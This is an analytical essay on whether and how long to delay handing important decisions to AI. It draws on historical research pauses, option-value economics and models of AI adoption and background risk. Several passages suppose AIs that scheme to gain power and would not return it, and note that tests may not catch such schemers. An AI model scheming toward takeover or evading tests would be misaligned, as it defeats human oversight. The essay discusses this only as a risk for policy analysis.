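A pause by one developer is the easiest kind to undo because competition ends it without anyone having to decide to. For the same reason, it may be too short. Bostrom puts current leads over competitors at a few months. A competitor that saw clear evidence of danger might agree to stop too, but the pause would eventually end as more companies caught up. A global prohibition could provide far more time, but only by removing the competition that would otherwise end it. The fact that a short pause is easy to undo therefore doesn't show that a long one would be.

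Bostrom thinks officials are less likely to keep a government ban too long if they imposed it for technical reasons than if a political movement had stigmatised the idea of superintelligence. Approval based on safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but officials could struggle to write standards precise enough to apply.

A more limited international pause may avoid some of these problems. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems became possible to build, neither would have a lead to use up. Their governments could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

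### How earlier pauses ended

The most encouraging precedent is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. In 1973 biologists put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biochemist Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter on 26 July 1974 asking scientists to stop such research until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Scientists everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and concluded, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict rules.

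The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued those rules in July 1976. They required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Laboratories doing the riskiest work needed airlocks and protective clothing, and some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The rules also included a procedure for amending them. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

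This pause had a definite event to end it, and the scientists who stopped were also the people who wanted to start again. There was also money to be made, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. Few of these conditions would hold for a global ban on advanced AI, which many of those bound by it might oppose from the start.

Gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, offers mixed evidence on whether a delay can be undone. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for deciding what to fund. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017)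 reports that the framework was a condition for lifting the pause and required an independent panel to assess the riskiest proposals before they were funded. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, some scientists were relieved and planned to resume their work, while others thought the framework left key questions open, such as how to publish results responsibly.

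President Trump ordered another pause on 5 May 2025, to last until the government had a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy", according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace a policy that was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service. Reason (2025) reported that September that they had missed the deadline. The government released the new policy on 28 July 2026. It bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

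A pause with a deadline and a stated condition led to a ban in under fifteen months. Officials may have had good reasons, since an accident with an enhanced virus could start a pandemic. But anyone who accepted the pause because they expected it to be temporary would have been wrong.

The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land has lasted much longer. The government adopted it in 1973 to protect people from sonic booms. According to FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), it was never meant to outlaw speed itself. Researchers at the time could not say how loud a boom was acceptable. Companies could apply for special authorisation, partly so that they could show that the booms from future aircraft did not reach the ground. The FAA expected more supersonic development than followed, and in *Special Flight Authorizations for Supersonic Aircraft* (2019) it asked whether to remove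 one provision that nobody had yet used.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The agency's 2026 proposal would allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. The FAA aims to finish the rule by mid-2027, about 54 years after the ban began.

The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land may have helped to prolong itself, because companies that could not sell those flights had less reason to develop the quieter aircraft that would have justified lifting it. A ban on advanced AI could do the same if it stopped the research needed to show that a system was safe.

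Countries have also reversed decisions to give up nuclear power. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010, but in 2010 it voted to allow replacements. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025. Rebuilding a nuclear industry, however, takes much longer than changing the policy. The two reactors at Barsebäck had closed by the time Sweden changed course. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, and repealing its phase-out law would not put dismantled plants back into service.

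Bans on human cloning have mostly lasted. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol forbids creating a person genetically identical to another and has no expiry date. Australia's parliament banned human cloning in 2002 but required a review, and in 2006 it allowed scientists to clone embryos for research while keeping the ban on cloned babies. Many people object to cloned babies on moral grounds, and few companies stand to profit from them, so there has been little pressure to lift these bans.

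Together these cases show that people can end a pause, sometimes within a year, and that a definite condition for ending it helps but doesn't guarantee that it will end. We can't use them to estimate the probability that a pause on AI would be ended, because there are only a handful and they are not a random sample. None was a worldwide ban backed by force, and in most of them the commercial and military pressure to resume was much weaker than it would be for AI. It is also hard to say which of the pauses were mistakes. A fifty-year ban may be wise, so a ban's length alone doesn't show that people fail to correct mistaken delays.

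### Could a delay mean never handing off?

Some people think AIs should eventually make most important decisions, and they would see a permanent delay as a disaster. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) favours handing such decisions to AIs that revise their values in response to moral argument. The essay is mostly about whether to hand off rather than when, but it warns that preventing handoff in the short term makes it less likely ever to happen.

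The essay's case for handoff is that AIs could be more virtuous than humans, better at hard problems and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Humans might also ignore good moral advice if its conclusions seemed strange. Most future beings may be digital minds, and Bentham's Bulldog fears that humans would neglect their suffering, as they have neglected the suffering of wild animals.

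Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best, AIs or people organise the world according to the right values. In the second, they follow a compromise among reasonable moral views. In the third, which is unguided, nobody optimises for any moral view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that the unguided future would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. A good handoff would probably lead to the best future if there are objective moral truths, and to the compromise if there are not. Without a handoff, the unguided future is likely. On these guesses, if there are moral truths, permanent human control would lose more than 99% of the value that people could have achieved, which is nearly as great a loss as extinction.

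These figures are extremely speculative. They depend on AIs being able to discover moral truths, and on humans continuing to ignore them. Someone who thinks human self-government is valuable in itself would also rate the unguided future much higher.

Bentham's Bulldog also applies the argument from irreversibility to human control. Humans have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods, so leaving power with them might be permanent too. Why, then, should human control that may later pass to AIs be less risky than AI control that may later pass back to humans? One answer is that humans who wait can still hand power to AIs later, unless they have locked in a ban, whereas AIs that schemed to gain power would not intend to return it. The two risks would be closer to equal if the AIs were known to be aligned.

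The disagreement is smaller in practice than it looks, because Bentham's Bulldog would wait before a handoff for strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming and for a record of good decisions where less was at stake. The essay gives no estimate of how much a pause would reduce the odds of an eventual handoff, and it suggests that AIs will probably make most important decisions in the long run, because competition favours those who let them. If so, a pause of a few years would be more likely to change when the handoff happens, and to which AIs, than to prevent it.

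Governments can also design a pause so that it is less likely to become permanent. One method is a sunset clause, under which the restrictions expire unless legislators renew them. Supporters of the pause then have to get it renewed, rather than opponents having to get it repealed. Carlsmith suggests such clauses for the institutions that enforce restraint, so that they don't become entrenched. But legislators may renew a pause out of habit, and a fixed expiry date may arrive before the AI is safe.

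Published conditions for resuming would tie the decision to evidence instead of a date. They would also make it harder to keep postponing without a reason, since officials would have to say which condition a developer had failed to meet. But the conditions must be achievable. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who demand a formal proof of safety or a very thorough consensus, because waiting has its own dangers.

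Commercial pressure may help prevent a permanent ban. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that humanity could stick to such a decision, because too many people would have the means and motive to break it. This is some reassurance to people who fear that a pause would last forever, but companies and governments would push just as hard to end a pause while AI was still dangerous.

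## The value of keeping the choice open

Economists' theory of when to put off an irreversible decision began with land use. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build on it later, but it cannot restore the wild valley after building. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that a government has an extra reason to wait if it expects to learn more about what the land is worth. Claude Henry published the same idea that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

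The size of this extra reason is called option value. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept of option value, which depended on people's dislike of risk and could be positive or negative. Quasi-option value applies even to someone who cares only about average results. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

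### The two-period formula

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version. A landowner can develop a piece of land in the first period or leave it wild. Developed land stays developed, but an owner who left the land wild can choose again in the second period, after learning exactly what each choice would bring.

Let B₁(1) be the first-period benefit of developing and B₁(0) the first-period benefit of leaving the land wild. B₂(1) and B₂(0) are the benefits in the second period of having developed land and wild land. The owner doesn't know these at first and can only form an expectation, written E. The owner's prospects are:

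- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]
- Wait and learn: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]
- Wait without learning: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

Option value is the gain from waiting with learning over waiting without it:

Option value = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}.

Learning before choosing lets the owner pick the better choice in each case, instead of whichever is better on average. Option value can't be negative, because the owner is free to ignore the information. It is zero if the same choice would be best whatever the owner learned.

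A positive option value is not enough to justify waiting. If developing looks better on present evidence, waiting is better only if the option value is greater than the cost of delay, B₁(1) − B₁(0), which is what the owner gives up in the first period.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built now is worth $1,100 on average, so the expected profit is $100. If the company waits a year, it will build only if the price rises, and its expected profit in today's money is about $295. Building now passes the usual test of a good investment, which is a positive expected profit, but waiting is almost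 three times as profitable.

Fisher argues that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the same as Arrow and Fisher's, but the two differ slightly in this example. Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting and learning with building now, which gives an option value of about $195. Arrow and Fisher compare it with waiting and learning nothing, which gives about $205. The difference is what the company loses by postponing a $100 profit for a year. Arrow and Fisher's version is more convenient for judging a delay because it separates the value of learning from the cost of waiting.

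### An illustration with handoff

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful handoff is worth 100 and a failed one, which is permanent, is worth 0. Lasting restraint, in which people never hand off, is worth 50. If a handoff now has a 0.8 probability of success, it is worth 80 on average, which is more than lasting restraint.

Now suppose developers can wait for a perfect test of whether the handoff would succeed. If the AI passes, they hand off and get 100. If it fails, they choose restraint and get 50. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. Without a test, they would hand off after the delay and get 80, so the option value is 10. Waiting is better than handing off immediately if the delay itself reduces the expected value by less than 10.

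Real tests make mistakes. If 80 of 100 AIs are good, a test that is right 90% of the time on good and bad systems alike passes 72 good AIs and 2 bad ones, and fails 8 good AIs and 18 bad ones. An AI that fails has only an 8 in 26 chance of being good, so developers should choose restraint in that case. Waiting for this test is worth 0.72 × 100 + 0.26 × 50 = 85.

A test that is right 70% of the time fails 24 good AIs and 14 bad ones. An AI that fails this test still has a 63% chance of being good, so handing off to it is worth 63, more than the 50 from restraint. Developers should hand off whatever the result, so they gain nothing by waiting for it.

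| Accuracy of the test | Chance that an AI is good if it fails | Best response to a fail | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Restraint | 90 |
| 90% | 31% | Restraint | 85 |
| 80% | 50% | Either | 80 |
| 70% | 63% | Hand off anyway | 80 |

With these numbers, a test is useless unless it is right more than 80% of the time. A test that is right 70% of the time provides some information, but information only has value if it can change the decision, and developers who start out 80% confident need strong evidence to change their minds.

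The kind of mistake the test makes also matters. Suppose good AIs always pass. If the test catches half of the bad ones, waiting is worth 85, and if it catches none, waiting is worth 80. If most of the remaining risk came from schemers, which are hard to catch, the option value would be small.

The result also depends on how much restraint is worth. If lasting restraint were worth only 1, which is close to what Bentham's Bulldog's guesses imply, even a perfect test would add just 0.2. However, people who valued restraint so little would build another AI and try again after a failed test. If the second attempt were worth 80, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96. Much of the value of keeping the choice open may come from these later attempts.

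Option value covers only what people gain by knowing more, but a delay can also make the AI safer. If a year of safety work raised the chance of success from 80% to 90%, handoff would be worth 90 even if no test could tell good AIs from bad ones. Someone can support a delay without expecting to learn whether a particular AI is safe, if the safety work makes enough difference.

### When irreversibility is not a reason to wait

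The rule that irreversibility favours waiting, sometimes drawn from this theory, has several exceptions. The simplest is when nobody learns anything during the delay. As Fisher notes, the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn by waiting. Advocates of a pause who appeal to option value should therefore be able to describe one finding that would lead developers to hand off to AI and another that would lead them to refuse.

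Another exception is that people may be able to learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. If a landowner could discover the effects of building only by building, it might be better to build on a small part of the land than to leave it all wild.

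Developers can learn a good deal about AIs without handing off, by testing them under control and studying how they work. But they can't observe how an AI would behave once it could really take over. A trust handoff would show them this, but perhaps only after they had lost the power to respond, and knowledge they can't act on is no reason to hand off.

Smaller experiments may be useful. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can deploy AI throughout its business, run a pilot or wait. Immediate full deployment partly ties the company to today's AI, so it gains less from later progress. A pilot costs less and teaches the company how to use AI while leaving the larger decision open. The pilot is worthwhile only if the company can use what it learns in that decision. A developer could run a similar pilot by letting AIs complete a research project unchecked and then auditing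 all of it. The audit would detect incompetence more reliably than it would detect scheming.

Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, 2000) cites Charles Kolstad's 1996 example of pollution control. If a country spends heavily on equipment to cut emissions and then learns that the damage is small, it can't easily recover the money. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to delay buying the equipment as well as a reason to delay polluting. Similarly, governments might build a global system to enforce restraint and then find that they didn't need it or can't dismantle it. If both choices close off options, one has to compare how much each would close off and how likely people are to regret it, rather than only show that one choice is irreversible.

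The theory gets harder when people can choose how much to do, rather than all or nothing. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that some of the standard conclusions then need to change. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a general condition for whether the prospect of better information should make people do more or less now. The condition concerns how the value of doing a little more now varies with people's beliefs about the future. Often nobody can say whether a real problem meets it. Kolstad, and Alistair and David Ulph in 1997, showed that the condition doesn't determine whether to do more or less now about pollutants that accumulate, such as greenhouse gases.

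Gollier and colleagues studied a good that may turn out to be toxic, where the harm depends on how much people have consumed in total. They compared a society that expects scientists to learn more about the harm with one that does not. Expecting to learn gives people a reason to consume more now, because they can cut back later if the news is bad. But they will also consume more later if the news is good, so they can expect to face more risk in the future, which is a reason to be careful now.

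Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists call people prudent if they save more when their future income is less certain. Gollier and colleagues found that better information calls for more caution now only if prudence is greater than twice risk aversion. For commonly used utility functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, prudence is proportional to γ + 1, so the condition is γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often assume values above 1, which would make the prospect of learning a reason for less caution. This holds with or without an irreversibility constraint. Irreversibility also makes no difference unless people would later want to reverse what they did, which for climate change would mean wanting negative emissions.

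A single trust handoff is closer to Arrow and Fisher's choice, mainly because it may close off every other option. But developers who relax their oversight a little each month add to a risk that builds up, as in the model of the toxic good. They can't assume that expecting better tests next year is a reason to go more slowly now. That expectation might instead tempt them to take more risk now and plan to tighten oversight later, which would be reasonable only if they could still tighten it then.

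### What models of AI adoption add

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply these ideas to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In their model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to the new one. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't go back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one, and they learn at the same rate however many sectors have switched.

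On these assumptions, the economy should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm. A sector should switch once its present gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using the technology if a disaster happens. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that people should eventually adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the possible damage is large. One reason is that the damage would grow faster too. Another is that more of the benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. If the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

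In one numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

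These figures are not a recommendation for how long to pause AI. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses little at first. The model also requires the growth rate to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which excludes the explosive growth some people expect from advanced AI, and it doesn't include rival countries. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the numbers and warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

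The assumption about learning is particularly doubtful for handoff. In the example, 20 years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 8%. That update is reasonable for misuse, which people would probably notice, but a quiet period is much weaker evidence against scheming.

Their results about companies are easier to apply. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and companies may also adopt it in the wrong order if the most harmful uses are profitable. Taxes can correct this if regulators know enough about each sector. A simpler policy is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors with little potential for harm adopt it at once and makes the others wait. A developer could follow the same principle by handing off well-understood tasks first and leaving the design of successor systems until last.

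Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his main model, people discover the harms of AI only by using it, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1, with a 60% chance of also doing damage of 2. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But if widespread use is certain to reveal any harm, and people can then stop, they also have a 40% chance of a further benefit of 1 in the next period, which is worth 0.4. Adopting AI therefore gains 0.2 on average, even though it is probably harmful, because people learn whether to keep using it.

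The result changes if people can't stop. Gans compares learning through use with "lab learning", which doesn't require anyone to adopt the technology. In the table, optimists are people who would adopt AI on present evidence and pessimists are people who would not.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt sooner | Optimists should wait; pessimists may adopt sooner, unless they are very pessimistic |
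| In the laboratory | No effect on first-period adoption | Optimists should wait; no effect on pessimists |

Gans is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. It is reasonable to assume that people would notice harms like these and respond. Gans also argues that laboratories may miss effects that depend on how people behave. For example, students might lose motivation when AI first makes assessment harder, yet later benefit from personal tuition.

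Applied to handoff, the model supports making small, reversible handoffs early and being more cautious about a large one. Gans also finds that preparing to limit harm can reduce the need to learn before adopting. For instance, if developers could reliably recover from a failed handoff, they would have less reason to wait for a better test.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. Scaling up a technology and waiting both provide information, but scaling up can't be reversed and waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects become visible only after enough use and time. The company deciding how fast to scale may know more than the regulator. It also gains more than society if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly.

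Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that, in their model, no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning. If the company chooses to scale more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and society benefits from that caution too.

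This fits well with proposals to restrain AI at each new level of capability rather than pause it once. A speed limit lets people keep learning from use while committing to only a little at a time. But it works only as well as the regulator can measure and enforce it, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since later systems did not cause significant harm and people learned a great deal from them.

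### Would later decision-makers use the option well?

The worked example assumes that whoever decides after the delay will act sensibly on the test result. But later leaders may be less careful than the present ones, under more pressure from rivals, or too frightened of AI to approve a safe system. Keeping the option open would then be worth little, and might even be harmful.

Suppose the test in the example is perfect but later leaders ignore its result. If they hand off regardless, waiting is worth 80, so the delay brings no benefit to offset any harm it does. If they refuse to hand off regardless, waiting is worth only 50. Even if the delay did no harm, a 25% chance of such a refusal would cancel the whole benefit of the test, since 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80. With these numbers, a government that can't lift a ban weakens the case for waiting more than one that ignores warnings.

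The objection is strongest against a long delay, because a lot can change and nobody knows who will be in charge. It is weaker against a delay of a few months under the same leaders. It also doesn't show that handing off now is wise, since present leaders may be as careless as future ones and would have less information. The objection favours acting now only if there is reason to expect later decisions to be worse by enough to outweigh whatever people learn by waiting.

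Carlsmith thinks an ideal civilisation, able to start and stop restraint rationally, would probably spend several years making superintelligence safe. Real governments may design their rules badly, and the harder the safety problem is, the more competent they need to be. He still favours what he calls "building the brakes", which means creating the ability to restrain AI in case stronger evidence shows that restraint is necessary. In his view, people who oppose this while admitting that humanity might need restraint to survive are planning to die if it does.

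Building brakes is different from using them. A government can create the ability to stop AI development while leaving developers free to continue, which avoids most of the costs of a delay. It does have to start early, as Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They make four assumptions:

1. AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years.
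2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks and benefits.
3. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws take a long time. If officials begin only when the danger is obvious, they will probably be too late to respond in a measured way. An unprepared government might also panic and impose harsher rules than necessary.

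Many of the measures they suggest would help officials find out what is happening. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to the government in confidence. Auditors would check whether companies followed their policies, and the law would protect employees who reported serious dangers. Government institutes would test new models, partly to give their staff experience. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule the US government proposed but later abandoned would have amounted to about five companies each sending an email every few months.

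They also want rules that officials can update. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the threshold much faster than legislators could have passed a new bill. Legislators could also write rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears.

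Winter and Bullock reject both leaving AI to the market and writing strict rules in advance. They think the first is unrealistic if AI becomes as important militarily as nuclear fission, since nobody would leave the ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. They distrust strict rules because governments have been bad at predicting technology. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 US law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost at once.

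Their proposal partly answers the sceptic, because governments can help later decision-makers choose better by giving them trained staff and reliable information. This wouldn't help much if those decision-makers had bad motives, and it could give them more power to abuse. For example, a regulator with detailed knowledge of every AI company would be useful to a government that wanted to control AI for its own ends.

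Winter and Bullock go further and say that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on such preparation. In their view, even a 5% chance that a measure has some positive effect would justify its cost many times over. That depends on the size of the effect and on the measure being unlikely to do harm. They warn against counterproductive measures, but a small chance of making matters worse could cancel a small chance of improving them. Preparation, like waiting, should be judged by whether it could lead to a better decision.

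It also helps if later officials will want to keep to the policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that, if there are finitely many levels of technology, an adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and remains worth following at every later stage, so a regulator would not need to bind itself in advance. But the proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. A new government that cares less about safety, or wants to keep AI restricted for other reasons, might still abandon the policy.

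Carlsmith's brakes would have to be stronger than the ones Winter and Bullock propose. Reports, audits and tests can show a government that a handoff would be dangerous, but they don't give it the power to stop one, least of all in another country. Winter and Bullock think an international treaty prohibiting frontier AI development would be bad policy, and in April 2026 they considered it politically unrealistic. Carlsmith would want governments to be able to monitor large data centres and verify that others had stopped too. Those abilities would take longer to build and be easier to misuse, but without them a government might learn that it should wait and be unable to do so.

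## Other catastrophes that can strike during a delay

Even if a government can enforce a delay, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that well-aligned AI might have prevented could end civilisation before the handoff. Waiting therefore has a downside even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival and ignores the people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

### Risks that build up and risks taken once

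Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, and it grows with the time spent there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls step risks transition risks.

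Nuclear war is a state risk for as long as countries keep nuclear weapons, and a handoff is a step risk. If the handoff were the only danger, people could avoid it by never handing off. But trustworthy and very capable AIs might end some of the state risks, for instance by countering new bioweapons or helping governments avoid war. Each year of delay would then expose people to those risks for another year.

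Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient is unlikely to die on any given day, but the risk adds up. Surgery is much more dangerous on the day, and a more skilful surgeon may become available later. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord similarly describes the present as a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along, rather than a cliff it can step back from.

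### When to stop waiting if only survival counts

The simplest model of this trade-off, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), assumes that a successful handoff ends all background risk and a failed one ends civilisation. In this model, the only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching a successful handoff.

Suppose people wait T years. If background risk is constant at s a year, the chance of escaping it for that long is e^(−sT). If handoff risk starts at p₀ and falls at a constant proportional rate r, it will have fallen to p = p₀e^(−rT) by the time they hand off. Their chance of survival is the chance of escaping background risk until the handoff, times the chance that the handoff succeeds:

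Survival = e^(−sT) × (1 − p).

Waiting slightly longer reduces handoff risk at a rate of rp a year. It also exposes people to background risk, but they lose by this only in cases where the handoff would have succeeded, so the cost is s(1 − p) a year. They should keep waiting while

rp > s(1 − p).

Rearranging this gives p > s/(r + s), so they should hand off as soon as handoff risk is at or below s/(r + s).

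For example, suppose handoff risk starts at 20% and r is 0.1, so the risk falls by about a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of handoff risk. If background risk is 0.1% a year, that year adds only 0.08 points to the total risk. After 30 years, handoff risk is down to 1%. Another year would remove about 0.1 points and add about 0.1 points, so the delay should end.

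| Background risk per year | Handoff risk at which to stop waiting | Length of the wait | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84.0% |
| 2.5% | 20% | None | 80.0% |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. With background risk at 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting raises the chance of survival from 80% to 91.7%. Another ten years raises it to 95.4%, and the last ten add only 0.7 percentage points. If the delay had any other serious downside, it would probably be right to end it well before year 30.

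The model also implies that people should not delay a handoff forever. Under a constant background risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and is certain to fall eventually. If safety research stopped making progress, even a very dangerous handoff would be better than none. This conclusion assumes that only a handoff can reduce background risk, but people might abolish nuclear weapons or learn to stop pandemics without one.

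A government might also apply the rule to its own survival instead of humanity's. If it thought it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would hand off at a risk of 9%, even if humanity as a whole should wait until the risk was 1%. Better safety methods could then backfire, because a method that reduced handoff risk from 12% to 8% might persuade this government to stop waiting and impose the 8% risk on everyone.

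### How large the background risk is

Nobody can measure s by counting how often civilisation has ended. Ord told Fitch that estimates of such risks have to be "evidential probabilities", which people form from the best available evidence and some reasoning about the future. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI. Without AI, that leaves about 7%, or a little under 0.08% a year if the risk is spread evenly. His definition of existential catastrophe covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including extinction, permanent collapse and inescapable dictatorship.

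*The Precipice* gives one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 89 experts and 80 superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-range political and economic questions. Participants forecast alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's.

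| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war, but their estimates for engineered pathogens differ by a factor of more than 300. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the tournament counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. The organisers also asked about pathogens in a single survey after the tournament, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so participants did not debate those forecasts as they did the others.

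Subtracting AI from the superforecasters' total leaves an extinction risk of about 0.6% by 2100, or less than 0.01% a year. Doing the same for disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity leaves about 7%, or 0.09% a year. The right figure for the model depends on how many of those disasters civilisation would recover from. Most would probably leave enough people to rebuild, though the survivors might handle a later handoff worse. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, with a median forecast of a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, including AI, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

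It is hard to know which forecasters to believe. The organisers can't check forecasts for 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best tended to expect less risk, but that may only show that superforecasters know how other superforecasters think. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so participants made their forecasts before most people had used a capable chatbot.

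More recent forecasts cover single causes. A survey published in 2024 asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Participants typically spent nine hours on it. Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* reports that the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Spread evenly over the period, those are roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. Only a fraction of wars that size would end civilisation, so s should be lower than either figure.

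Nuclear risk varies over time, however. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) recalls that President Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was one in three. In 2022, US agencies thought there was a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. If most of the danger comes in crises like these, a year's delay adds little nuclear risk in calm times but a great deal during a crisis.

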